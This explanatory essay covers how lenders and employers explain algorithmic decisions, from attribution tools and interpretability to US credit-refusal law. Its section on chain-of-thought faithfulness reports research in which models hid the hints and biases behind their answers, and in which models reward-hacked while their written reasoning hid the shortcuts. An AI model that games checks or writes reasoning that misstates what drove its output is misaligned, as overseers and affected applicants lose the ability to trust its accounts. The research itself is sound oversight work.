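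One assumption is that people can change one factor without changing the others. Suppose a lender writes to an applicant that she needs to earn $5,000 more. She finds a better-paid job, but the model also counts length of employment, which drops to zero, and the lender refuses her again. If she had waited for a raise in her old job, both factors would have improved, and a raise of less than $5,000 might have been enough. The letter gave her no reason to think changing jobs was risky.

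Another assumption is that the lender's data can show which changes are small. Barocas and colleagues imagine two lenders: in one's data, an extra year in a job is equivalent to $5,000 of income, and in the other's, to $10,000. Neither figure reflects how hard the change would be for a particular applicant, who may be ill or caring for a relative. The lender also doesn't know about her other plans. Staying in a job to improve a credit application is poor advice for someone who needs the health insurance that a new employer offers.

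The advice can also fail because of the model itself. A model might score people who have spent two to four years in their job higher than those who have stayed for five, so someone who follows the advice for too long would lose the benefit. Or the lender may retrain the model before the applicant reapplies. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell have proposed treating a counterfactual as a promise, which would oblige the lender to approve anyone who made the stated change. That would protect applicants, but the lender would bear any losses if the old model turned out to be wrong.

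A counterfactual can also hide the most objectionable part of a decision. If the lender in the earlier example considered race instead of the missed payment, it might refuse applicants with high card use only when they are Black. It could still truthfully tell a refused applicant, "If you had used your card less, we would have approved the loan." That would also be more practical advice than citing race, which the applicant cannot change. Barocas and colleagues warn that explanations focused on what is easiest to change may lead people to believe they had control over a decision that depended on race. A list of the factors that weighed most heavily against the applicant would be less useful for planning but more useful for deciding whether to complain.

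If one set of changes would qualify an applicant for an expensive loan and another would qualify her for a cheap one, a lender could serve its own interests by describing only the changes that lead to the more profitable loan. Barocas and colleagues see no easy remedy. To give advice that suits the applicant, the lender would need to know a great deal about her private life. It could instead offer many counterfactuals and let her choose, but enough of them would reveal the model, which lenders want to keep secret.

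### Tests on lending models

FinRegLab, an American non-profit research centre, worked with Stanford researchers to test explanation tools on credit models, and published the first results in April 2022. The expanded version, *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023), used real credit records from 2009 to 2017. The researchers selected 3,000 credit card applicants whose chance of default was above 10 per cent according to one of their models, and treated them as refused. They asked five companies to name the four factors that contributed most to each refusal, and ran four open-source explanation tools themselves.

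Nobody knew the true reasons, so the researchers used indirect tests of faithfulness. In one, they looked for another applicant with nearly the same values on the four factors. If the model would approve that person, something other than the four factors must have mattered. In another, they improved the four factors and checked whether the model would now approve the applicant. These are the average results for two complex models, a neural network and a combination of decision trees, each with hundreds of inputs:

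| | SHAP, ranked by harm to the applicant | LIME | Four random factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar applicants whom the model would approve | 4% | 28% | 33% |
| Refused applicants approved after the change | 13% | 3% | 2% |

The best tools clearly identified factors that affected the decision, while LIME did little better than chance. How a lender uses a tool matters too. Some versions of SHAP ranked factors by the size of their contribution, whether for or against the applicant, and did worse than versions that considered only factors counting against the applicant. LIME did poorly only on complex models. On a simple model with few inputs, improving the factors LIME named led to approval for 16 per cent of applicants, compared with 9 per cent for SHAP when it considered only harmful factors.

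Even good tools often identified different factors. On the complex models, two versions of SHAP that ranked factors by harm shared an average of 1.8 of their four factors, and two versions of LIME shared 0.3. When Blattner and colleagues grouped factors by what they described, such as loan balances or serious late payments, the SHAP average rose to about 2.3. So some of the disagreement was between factors that described nearly the same thing, which would matter little in a letter that used broad categories.

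The reasons also depended on the model. Suppose people with high card use nearly always have high total debt. A model that relies on card use could be just as accurate as one that relies on total debt, and refuse mostly the same people. One lender would cite card use and the other total debt, and each would be right about its own model. In the FinRegLab tests, the same type of tool applied to two different models identified at most 30 per cent of the same factors for the same applicant. The overlap was highest between the two complex models. It was lower with the simpler models, partly because they had far fewer inputs. The comparison did not hold accuracy fixed, so it shows that reasons vary between plausible models, but not how much they would vary between equally accurate ones.

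Blattner and colleagues also asked companies to propose changes, ideally no more than four, that would get each applicant approved within a year. For a simple model, the companies proposed eight changes on average, which would have got 80 per cent of applicants approved. For the neural network, they proposed 137, which would have got only 27 per cent approved. One tool achieved 98 per cent on the tree-based model, but it proposed an average of 235 changes per person. Many of the proposed changes were also unrealistic. For the neural network, 43 per cent were larger than any change the researchers had seen over a year. The results might be better for people who only just missed approval, since the sample included many whose estimated risk was far above the limit.

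For about 35 per cent of applicants, none of the factors a company gave as reasons for the refusal was among those it proposed changing. A lender with room for four reasons in its letter may therefore have to choose between explaining the refusal and telling applicants what to do next.

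## Explaining the steps between input and output

If two models always give the same output for the same input, their attributions and counterfactuals will also be the same, even if one model reaches its outputs in a way that no employer would openly defend.

### Two routes to the same score

Say that the applicant in 310th place graduated in 1996 and that her CV scored 62. One model could arrive at that number by counting the years since her training, on the grounds that knowledge goes out of date:

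score = 80 − 0.6 × (2026 − graduation year)

Another could assume that people graduate at 22, work out her age and deduct points for it:

age = 2026 − graduation year + 22

score = 80 − 0.6 × (age − 22)

The second model adds a step to the first without changing any CV's score. Every attribution and counterfactual is also the same for both. For example, both would have given her a score of 74 if she had graduated in 2016. Only an account of the steps shows that one of them ranks people by age.

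The difference in steps may not matter much when the formulas are this simple and both models give every applicant the same score. Older applicants lose the same number of points under both, so an employer who could not defend the second model should probably worry about the first as well.

But a real CV contains other clues to age, so the two routes can give different scores. Suppose a man started work in 1998, at 22, and finished a degree in 2021. The first model gives him 80 − 0.6 × 5 = 77. If the second takes his age from his first job, it gives him 80 − 0.6 × 28, or about 63. An employer who tried both models on a few hundred ordinary CVs might see almost no difference, because few people graduate at 45. Someone who knew about the age step would know to test late graduates, and could expose the step with two CVs that differed only in the date of the first job.

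An employer or auditor can study the steps between input and output by choosing a model simple enough to read, examining the activity inside a neural network, or having a language model write out its reasoning before it answers.

### Models simple enough to read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for readable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). Rudin objects to building a complex model and then running a second program to explain it. If the second program always matched the first, a bank could use the second alone. If it doesn't, some of its explanations are false. Rudin also doubts that the complexity adds much accuracy. Many different models usually perform about equally well on the same data, and a large enough set of them is likely to include one that people can read.

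The objection to second programs is stronger against LIME, which substitutes a simple formula for the model, than against rerunning the model itself. A lender that reruns an application with lower card use sees exactly what the model does with that application. The argument about accuracy is unproven, but there is reason to expect it to hold in lending. People default because they fall ill, divorce or lose their jobs, and a loan file records little of this in advance, so making a model more complex soon stops improving its predictions.

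Rudin gives the example of a list of rules that a program derived from the records of defendants in Florida. It predicts a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. On those records it was about as accurate as COMPAS, which may use more than 100 factors. Many people would object to the use of age and sex, but a defendant's lawyer can see at a glance that the rules rely on them.

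In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO released the records of about 10,000 applicants for home equity credit lines and invited researchers to build a black-box model and explain it. Rudin's team submitted a readable model instead. It combined ten small scores, each covering a topic such as late payments, and was as accurate as the neural networks the team compared it with. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) compared seven kinds of readable model with seven common alternatives on 20 datasets laid out in rows and columns, as credit records are. These readable models draw a curve for each factor and add up the results. The paper found no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability.

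*Predictably Unequal* (2022), a study of millions of American mortgages by Fuster and colleagues, did find that a simpler model was slightly less accurate. A random forest predicted default with an AUC of about 0.863, against 0.852 for ordinary logistic regression and 0.857 for logistic regression with factors such as income and credit score sorted into bands. Compared with the banded version, the forest would correctly rank about six more out of every 1,000 pairs of a borrower who defaulted and one who did not. Few applicants would notice the difference, but a lender with a very large portfolio would, and it would pass some of its losses on to borrowers as higher interest.

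The FinRegLab tests showed that readable models also make it easier to advise refused applicants. A lender that insists on an opaque model should therefore at least have to show how much more accurate it is than a readable one on the lender's own data.

The case is weaker for hiring. A readable model needs columns with clear meanings, and a CV is free text. The employer could have a language model extract facts, such as four years of relevant experience, and then score them with a short formula. A recruiter could check each extracted fact against the CV, so this would be a real improvement on an unexplained score of 62. But the process would still be opaque wherever the extraction calls for judgement, and deciding which experience is "relevant" is much of the work of ranking candidates.

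Being able to read a formula also doesn't tell you what its numbers stand for. If the employer's formula deducts 0.6 points for each year since graduation, anyone can see the deduction, but it could reflect outdated knowledge or past managers' dislike of older workers, which entered the formula through their ratings. The employer still has to find out which. Models also stop being readable as they grow, since nobody can keep 300 curves in mind.

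### Reading a neural network from the inside

When nothing simpler can replace the network, researchers can try to work out its steps directly, an approach called mechanistic interpretability. As a network processes text, each of its units, or neurons, produces a number called an activation. A feature is a pattern of activations that appears when the text is about a particular thing, such as Texas. A circuit is a set of features and the connections through which they strengthen or weaken one another.

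Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced a circuit of this kind in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They asked the model Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". The trace ran as follows:

1. The word "Dallas" activated features for Dallas, and these activated features for Texas, a word that the prompt did not contain.
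2. The word "capital" activated features that favour naming a capital city.
3. The Texas and capital features together activated features for Austin, which produced the answer.

To check this, the researchers replaced the Texas activations with activations for California. The model then answered "Sacramento". They also found a more direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model was using a two-step route and a shortcut at once.

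A model scoring a CV might infer age from a graduation date, just as a model can infer Texas from Dallas. To check, an investigator would look for features that become active for older people, replace them with those for younger people, and see whether the score rises.

Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks came close to doing this for race and gender in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025). They asked several language models to choose applicants to interview. When the prompt included realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture and an instruction to be selective, interview rates differed by up to 12 per cent, favouring Black candidates over white candidates and women over men. Subtle cues, such as the college a candidate had attended, were enough to produce a gap, and telling the models not to discriminate did not solve the problem.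 In models whose parameters are public, Karvonen and Marks then found and neutralised the patterns of activation that distinguished the groups. The gap usually fell below 1 per cent and always below 2.5, with little loss in the models' other abilities. The decisions changed when the researchers altered these patterns, so the patterns must have influenced the decisions.

Finding a pattern without altering it would have been much weaker evidence. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) named their paper, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, after a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and the standard analysis found apparent signs of brain activity. They point out that the main interpretability methods, including some that test causes, can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random parameters, which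 have learned nothing. They recommend testing each finding against explicit alternatives. In the CV case, an investigator could also look for age in an untrained network. They would probably find it, because any network that receives a graduation date carries some trace of age. Finding age in the trained model would therefore not show that the model uses it.

The main obstacle is scale. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their method for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Anthropic estimated in 2025 that a person needed a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of a few dozen words. The employer has 400 CVs, and each can run to several hundred words.

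Researchers disagree about how hard these steps are to explain. The usual view has been that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, so researchers must train a second model to separate them. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field misread its early evidence for this. The paper estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90 per cent of the units studied have one main function, about 7 per cent have two related ones, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 could interpret only about 1.7 per cent of the neurons in an earlier model. A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), similarly finds that neurons are predictable and that short descriptions can capture what they do.

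Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job. If the hypothesis is right, investigators don't need the second model and don't have to worry about whether it is accurate. They would still have to work out how an enormous number of individually readable neurons combined to turn one CV into a score of 62.

Two leading laboratories no longer treat a complete account of a network's mechanisms as their main goal. Smith and co-authors report in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems in 2025. Anthropic announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that the team used to aim for a full understanding of these mechanisms and now favours work that can improve safety within about 18 months.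 A complete account has proven difficult, while translating internal activity into text is proving feasible. Anthropic already uses such translations to monitor its models, but does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

Anthropic's translation method uses two copies of the language model. The first turns a set of activations into a written description. The second sees only the description and tries to reconstruct the activations. Training rewards the pair for close reconstructions, so the description has to carry information about the activations. People can read the description, whereas earlier tools produced output that was itself complex, according to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) found that the descriptions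 became more informative during training in all three models they tested. The descriptions also revealed things about users that a model could infer from context, such as gender or occupation.

If the description for a CV included "probably in her fifties", it would suggest to an employer worried about age that the model had inferred something the applicant never stated. But training rewards good reconstruction rather than truth, and *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary on the method, warns that descriptions can contain false claims and vary with the layer of the network they come from. It recommends independent checks before an auditor treats a repeated theme as a finding. Other tools could help with those checks. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report preliminary progress on one that identifies the concepts a model represents partway through its processing.

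Banks have begun to take an interest in mechanistic interpretability. In October 2026, Cesa and Cardona Castellanos interviewed two Barclays analysts about their method for using it to monitor AI (*Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability*). But all of these methods require access to a model's activations, and an employer who rents a language model over the internet normally sees only the text it produces.

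### Reasoning that a model writes before it answers

That text can include an account of the steps, because many language models write out their working before they answer. Researchers call this the chain of thought. The employer could keep it as a record of why a CV scored 62. It is more plausibly an explanation than reasons the model gives later, because it can influence the score. But the model also does a lot of computation between one word and the next, and none of it has to appear in the text.

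Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 did not match its computation. The model used one group of features for the approximate size of the answer and another for its last digit. When they asked how it had reached 95, it described the standard school method of carrying the one.

To measure faithfulness, researchers usually add a cue to a question, see whether the answer changes, and check whether the written reasoning mentions the cue. For one test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues showed models solved multiple-choice problems in which the right answer was always A. The models then leaned towards A on new problems. Biasing cues like this lowered accuracy by up to 36 per cent. Of 426 explanations that supported a biased answer, only one mentioned the cue.

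Those models had no special training in reasoning. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two that did. They added hints to questions, such as a statement that a professor favoured a certain answer. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. Both models are now old, and questions rarely contain planted hints.

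The hiring study by Karvonen and Marks is closer to the decisions at issue here. Race and gender changed which candidates the models chose to interview, but a recruiter who read the models' written reasoning would have found ordinary remarks about experience and skills, and no sign that race or gender had mattered.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) extended this kind of test to lending. The researchers had a program suggest features that might sway a language model, write versions of each application with and without them, and flag any feature that changed decisions without appearing among the model's stated reasons. On hiring, loan and university admission tasks, they found biases that earlier studies had identified, including race and gender, and some that nobody had been looking for, such as fluency in Spanish and formal writing. Some of these might be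 relevant to a particular job, but it is harder to see why a formal tone should help someone get a loan. A refused applicant who read the model's reasons would not learn that tone had affected the decision.

Training can widen the gap between what a model does and what it writes. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to a model's written reasoning. A shortcut here is a way to pass an automatic check without doing the task. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions increased by 26 per cent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning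 them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

If those signs are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number left unmentioned roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46. This was one small run that did not produce a released model, but in a similar Google run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed about the same. Google gives the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning.

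An employer could make the same mistake with good intentions. Suppose it fine-tunes a model to rank CVs and penalises any reasoning that mentions age. Training can reduce the penalty most quickly by removing the word from the reasoning. Age may still affect the score as much as before, but the reasoning would no longer show it.

A training penalty can make a model's stated reasoning misleading even when the penalty has another purpose. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes training runs that penalised a model for moving too far from its original pattern of word choices. The model learned to take shortcuts while its reasoning described an honest attempt at the task.

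Newer models may also have less need to write down their steps. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model may still need to write out its steps to keep track of them on a hard mathematical problem. But it can score a CV in one step, so any reasoning it writes there contributes less to the score and is weaker evidence of how the model reached it.

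Written reasoning is still worth reading because it can contain evidence that a model used an improper factor, although it can't prove that the model didn't. At the start of Google's training run, almost nine in ten of the model's shortcuts appeared in its written reasoning. If the reasoning about the applicant in 310th place notes that she graduated in 1996 and may retire soon, the employer has a good reason to stop and investigate. If it lists her experience as a strength and leaves out her age, the employer has learned very little about whether age mattered.

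### Which questions need an account of the steps

Most of an applicant's questions are about inputs and outputs, and the bank can answer them by rerunning the model. A full trace of the computation would not help her, and the EU's highest court has said that a list of every step is not an adequate explanation.

| Question | Can rerunning the model answer it? |
|---|---|
| Would the bank have approved me without these defaults? | Yes |
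| Do CVs score lower on average under female names? | Yes, with enough CVs |
| Does the model treat a graduation date as a sign of age? | Partly |
| Is there a harmful rule that nobody has thought to test? | Only by luck or a wide search |
| Which part of the model should a developer repair? | Rarely |

The question about age is difficult because the employer cannot change one thing at a time. Deleting the graduation date removes both a clue to the applicant's age and the evidence of how recent her training is. If her score rises, either could be the reason. The employer can build a fairly strong case by adding and removing other clues, such as the date of her first job. Someone with access to the model's activations could instead alter the inferred age and leave the date alone, which is a more direct test if the tool used to find age in the activations is accurate.

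For the last two questions, the account of steps is for an auditor or developer, who will find it most useful for choosing what to test next. Using it this way also limits the harm if it is wrong. Suppose a translation of a model's activations falsely suggests that the model inferred an applicant's age. An employer who checks this with test CVs loses an afternoon, but an applicant who is given the translation as the reason for her rejection has no way to discover the mistake.

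## Credit refusals in the United States

American lenders had to give reasons for refusing credit long before they used machine learning. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 prohibited them from discriminating by sex or marital status. In 1976 Congress added race, age, religion and other grounds, along with a right to a statement of reasons. The Senate committee behind the amendments expected that lenders would discriminate less if they knew they had to explain their refusals. It also wanted refused applicants to learn where their finances fell short and to have a chance to correct wrong information. Vredenburgh later defended a right to explanation with much the same arguments.

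The detailed rules are in Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) took over from the Federal Reserve in 2011. They cover both business and personal credit, whether a loan officer or a model makes the decision.

### What the lender must send

The duty to notify applies when a lender takes "adverse action". Usually this means refusing to grant credit on roughly the terms requested. It also includes refusing a request for a higher credit limit, and closing an account or worsening its terms unless the lender does the same to nearly all similar accounts. If a lender offers a smaller loan and the applicant accepts it, the lender has not taken adverse action. An informal enquiry can also trigger the duty. The CFPB's official commentary on the notice rules, *Comment for 1002.9*, gives the example of a lender who tells someone that it would not approve a mortgage because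 of a past bankruptcy.

Suppose the loan applicant with two recent defaults lives in the United States and earns $900 a month. The procedure is as follows:

1. Once the bank has all the information it normally considers, it has 30 days to tell her its decision.
2. If it refuses, it must send her its reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. She then has 60 days to ask, and the bank has 30 days to reply.
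3. The reasons must be specific, and they must be the principal ones. The bank cannot simply cite its internal standards or a failed score.
4. If the bank used a credit report, it must also give her the information that the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires.

Regulation B does not specify how many reasons a lender must give for refusing credit. The commentary advises that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant, but it does not allow a lender to leave out a principal reason. A lender that had enough information to decide also cannot give "incomplete application" as the reason.

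The Fair Credit Reporting Act notice covers the data behind the decision. It names the credit bureau that supplied the report and tells the applicant that she can get a free copy and dispute mistakes. If the lender used a credit score, the notice must include the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one of them is the number of recent credit enquiries. Those factors explain the score, which may be only one part of the lender's decision, so listing them does not satisfy the separate duty to give reasons for the refusal.

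An applicant whose file contains someone else's defaults benefits from both notices. She learns from the reasons that defaults counted against her, and from the other notice where the record came from and how to correct it. American credit law provides access to both the reasons and the file, while critics of a right to explanation suggest giving people only a copy of their file.

However, the protection depends on where the lender got its data. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) gives the example of an applicant refused because of her rental history. If a reporting company supplied the record, the lender must identify that company, but if she uploaded her own bank statements, there is no outside source to identify.

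### How a lender chooses the reasons

Regulation B does not prescribe a method for choosing the principal reasons. Its commentary describes two acceptable methods for lenders that use a scoring system. In both, the lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with a group's average and cites the factors on which the applicant falls furthest below it. The group can be all applicants or only those who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. A lender may also use any other method that produces results substantially similar to those of either method.

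The choice of group can change the reasons. Suppose the bank uses a scorecard that adds up points for four factors, with a pass mark of 200:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent defaults | 10 | 50 | 40 | 55 | 45 |
| Income | 20 | 42 | 22 | 60 | 40 |
| Card use | 20 | 48 | 28 | 50 | 30 |
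| Length of employment | 55 | 61 | 6 | 62 | 7 |
| Total | 105 | 201 | 96 | 227 | 122 |

If the bank gives two reasons, it will cite defaults and card use under the first method, and defaults and income under the second. The difference matters to the applicant because she can probably reduce her card debt more easily than raise her income. If the bank gives three reasons, both methods produce the same three factors, but in different orders.

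An applicant who acts on accurate reasons for a refusal may still be refused. If this applicant raised her points for defaults, card use and income to the average of people who just passed, she would score 195, and the bank would still refuse her.

The bank also doesn't have to say how a factor affected its decision. It may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". It must cite a factor that mattered, such as the age of a car, even if the applicant cannot see what it has to do with repaying a loan. She can often guess what would have been better if the bank used a simple scorecard, but if it used a neural network, she may not be able to tell from the factor's name which way to change it.

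The commentary dates from 1985, when credit scoring typically meant a scorecard like the one above. In a neural network, the effect of each factor can depend on all the others, so there are no separate points to compare. SHAP can extend the same idea to such models. For a scorecard that only adds up points, it gives exactly the shortfalls in the table if the lender uses the same comparison group. But for a model without points, it is unclear what a method's results must be "substantially similar" to.

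When a bank uses both a model and a loan officer to decide on an application, Regulation B requires it to give accurate reasons from whichever stage the applicant failed. If the model passes her and the officer then refuses her, the bank must cite what the officer reviewed. If her score falls into a grey band and the officer then refuses her, the reasons must come from both the model and the officer's review.

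### Three letters

Suppose the bank in the running example has checked that the two defaults and the low income were the main reasons for its model's estimate. A compliant letter could read, in shortened form:

> We have refused your application of 2 November for a personal loan of $5,000. Our principal reasons were your income and two recent defaults on credit accounts. We relied partly on a report from the credit bureau named below. The bureau did not make this decision and cannot tell you the reasons for it. You have 60 days to ask the bureau for a free copy of the report, and you can dispute anything in it that is wrong. Federal law prohibits lenders from discriminating on grounds that include race, sex, marital status and age. The agency named below enforces that law for this bank.

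The full letter would use the longer anti-discrimination wording in Regulation B, and would give any credit score that the bank had relied on. This letter would not comply:

> Thank you for your application. Our credit model used more than 400 pieces of information about you. Unfortunately, your score did not meet our internal standards.

A credit refusal notice that cites only a failed score and the lender's internal standards is inadequate, because neither is a sufficient reason. The applicant can recognise this fault without knowing anything about the model.

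A letter can also break the rules while looking just like the compliant one. Suppose the bank cites "length of employment" because it appears on a standard checklist, even though it hardly affected her score. The reason is specific, but she has no way to tell that it is false, because finding out would require comparing the letter with the model.

### The CFPB's withdrawn circulars

In May 2022 the CFPB issued Circular 2022-03, which reminded lenders that they must give applicants an explanation even if they used advanced algorithms to decide (CU Times, 2022). The CFPB held that a lender may not use a model so complex that it cannot give accurate reasons, and that failing to understand its own model does not excuse it. The consultancy Federal Financial Analytics, in *AI Adverse-Action Requirements* (2022), told lenders to fix any opacity that kept them from issuing compliant notices. The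 CFPB did not ban tools that explain a finished model, but warned that lenders must be able to check their accuracy, which may not be possible for less interpretable models.

Under another CFPB circular, *Circular 2023-03* (2023), a lender could rely on the checklist of common reasons in the CFPB's sample letters only if the reasons it ticked were specific and were the principal ones. The CFPB was concerned about models that use unusual data, such as records of people's shopping. A lender that cut someone's credit limit because of where she shopped would probably have had to say more than "purchasing history". *CFPB Circular On AI Credit Denials At Odds With Existing Law*, an article in Law360, objected that the CFPB had departed from the law. The circular is in some tension with the official commentary, which lets a lender name a factor without explaining its effect, though a lender can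 identify a factor precisely without saying how it counted.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis's *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*. The withdrawal did not change lenders' legal duties, because circulars are policy statements that impose no legal requirements on outside parties, as the CFPB's *About Consumer Financial Protection Circulars* explains. The official commentary, which the CFPB left in place, still requires the reasons a lender gives to accurately describe the factors it considered or scored. A lender that does not know what its model relied on cannot meet that requirement.

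Enforcement has changed more than the duty to explain refusals. Since February 2025, the CFPB has dismissed most of its enforcement actions, according to Morgan Lewis. Bank regulators, the Justice Department and refused applicants can still enforce the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, but an applicant who receives a false but plausible reason is unlikely to know that she has a case.

### The removal of disparate impact

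On 22 April 2026 the CFPB published a rule that removed disparate impact from Regulation B, effective 21 July. Since 1977 the regulation had recognised an "effects test". Under this test, a lender could be liable for a neutral practice that harmed one group much more than others, unless the practice met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet as well by less unequal means.

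Suppose a lender can choose between two equally accurate models. One approves 60 per cent of white applicants and 40 per cent of Black applicants, and the other approves 58 and 50 per cent. Under the old test, a lender that chose the first model could be liable even if it did not intend to discriminate. Under the revised regulation, it is liable only for intentional discrimination, which includes deliberately using a neutral factor as a proxy for race.

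The CFPB's argument in the final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), is mainly about the wording of the Act:

1. In a 2015 housing case, the Supreme Court held that a discrimination law covers disparate impact if its text refers to the consequences of actions and this reading fits the law's purpose.
2. The employment and housing laws contain such language, for example "otherwise adversely affect" and "otherwise make unavailable".
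3. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination "on the basis of" race, sex and other grounds, and contains no similar phrase.
4. Therefore the Act does not cover disparate impact, and the committee reports on which the Federal Reserve relied in 1977 cannot change that.

The CFPB adds that fear of disparate-impact liability may lead lenders to consider race to even out their results. It also thinks this liability may burden AI developers and hold back models that could expand access to credit.

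Most of the roughly 64,500 public comments opposed the proposal. Critics replied that the Supreme Court used the words "on the basis of" in *Griggs*, the 1971 employment case that established disparate impact, and that a 1976 Senate report named *Griggs* as a guide for credit. They also pointed out that the 2015 decision applied disparate impact to a second housing provision that has no language about effects. This last point is a serious difficulty for the CFPB, which answers that the second provision has an exemption beside it that would be pointless without disparate-impact liability, whereas the credit law has nothing comparable. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, objects in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026) that agencies and courts had taken the opposite view for 50 years. The CFPB responds that few appeals courts have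 decided the question, and that none of them analysed the text.

Critics also argued that people need disparate-impact liability most when an automated model makes the decision, because intent is then hard to prove. The ban on deliberate proxies does not fully answer this, since a learning algorithm can come to use a neutral factor as a proxy for race without anyone designing it to. The CFPB accepts that creditors will no longer be liable under the Act for unintended effects, and says this was Congress's choice.

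Two non-profit groups and two companies sued on 27 May 2026. The companies, BLDS and SolasAI, provide statistical analysis and software (Consumer Finance Monitor, *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule*, 2026), so they may also have a commercial interest in lenders testing for disparate impact. The plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case continues. Written arguments run until 12 January 2027, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), which predicts that the losing side will appeal and that the Supreme Court may well agree with the CFPB.

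The rule did not change the duty to give reasons, and NCLC lists adverse action notices among the parts of Regulation B it left alone. Applicants can still bring disparate-impact claims over mortgages under the Fair Housing Act, and over other loans under some state laws. But someone refused a credit card in a state without such a law can no longer bring a claim based on measured outcomes, unless a court rejects the CFPB's reading. An adverse action notice cannot replace that claim, because accurate reasons for one refusal do not show how often the lender refuses other members of the applicant's group.

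### Whether the law blocks opaque models

Regulation B requires a lender to know which factors mattered most in a refusal, but it does not require a model that people can read. The lender can try to identify those factors by rerunning the model with changed inputs. It does not have to trace the steps between input and output or explain why a factor predicts default. Amodei's claim that the law blocks opaque models in mortgage lending is therefore too strong. The same duty applies to credit cards and car loans.

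The law rules out a model if the lender cannot establish the principal reasons for a refusal. The number of models this excludes depends on the tools available to explain them. Given the FinRegLab results, a lender could make a reasonable case for using a neural network with one of the better versions of SHAP, but not with LIME. Even the better versions often gave different results from one another, which is a problem because lenders may not omit a principal reason. Grouping reasons into broader categories reduces these differences, but a category can become too vague to count as a specific reason.

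Regulation B is harder to comply with when a language model reads the whole loan file. The duty to describe the factors "actually considered or scored" is easiest to apply when there is a list of factors, which free text doesn't provide. A lender's letter would be inaccurate if it copied the model's stated reasons and those reasons left out something that had changed the decision, such as the formal tone in the study by Arcuschin and colleagues. Amodei's claim is closest to the truth for systems like this. As with CVs, a lender could avoid much of the problem by using the language model only to extract facts for a conventional model to score.

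Some companies make machine-learning models easier to explain by restricting them in advance. In 2018 the credit bureau Equifax announced a neural network for credit scoring, constrained so that each factor could push the score in only one direction. With such a model, an applicant who is told the name of a factor can usually tell which way to change it. Other companies offer tools for finding the reasons for a decision after a model has made it.

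### Evidence on the letters themselves

Little published evidence shows how accurate or useful real refusal letters are. FinRegLab tested explanation tools on past credit records, not the letters that lenders sent. Lenders report reasons for many mortgage refusals to the government, but in broad categories that they choose themselves, so the data cannot show whether the reasons are true. Even this information will be missing for small-business loans, because a rule of 1 May 2026 removed reasons for refusal from the data that lenders must report, according to the CFPB's overview page for the regulation, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*. The CFPB has also announced in its *Recent updates* that it will stop the discretionary publication of consumers' complaint narratives, which might have included accounts of misleading letters.

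A regulator with access to the model could check the reasons given in refusal letters with fairly little effort. It could take a sample of refused applications, set each factor in turn to the value of a typical approved applicant, and see how far the estimate moves. Suppose that removing the defaults lowers the estimate for the example applicant from 0.8 to 0.55, while longer employment lowers it only to 0.79. A letter that cites her employment and omits the defaults is then almost certainly wrong. The regulator should also change factors together, because two factors that matter only in combination may show little effect when changed separately.

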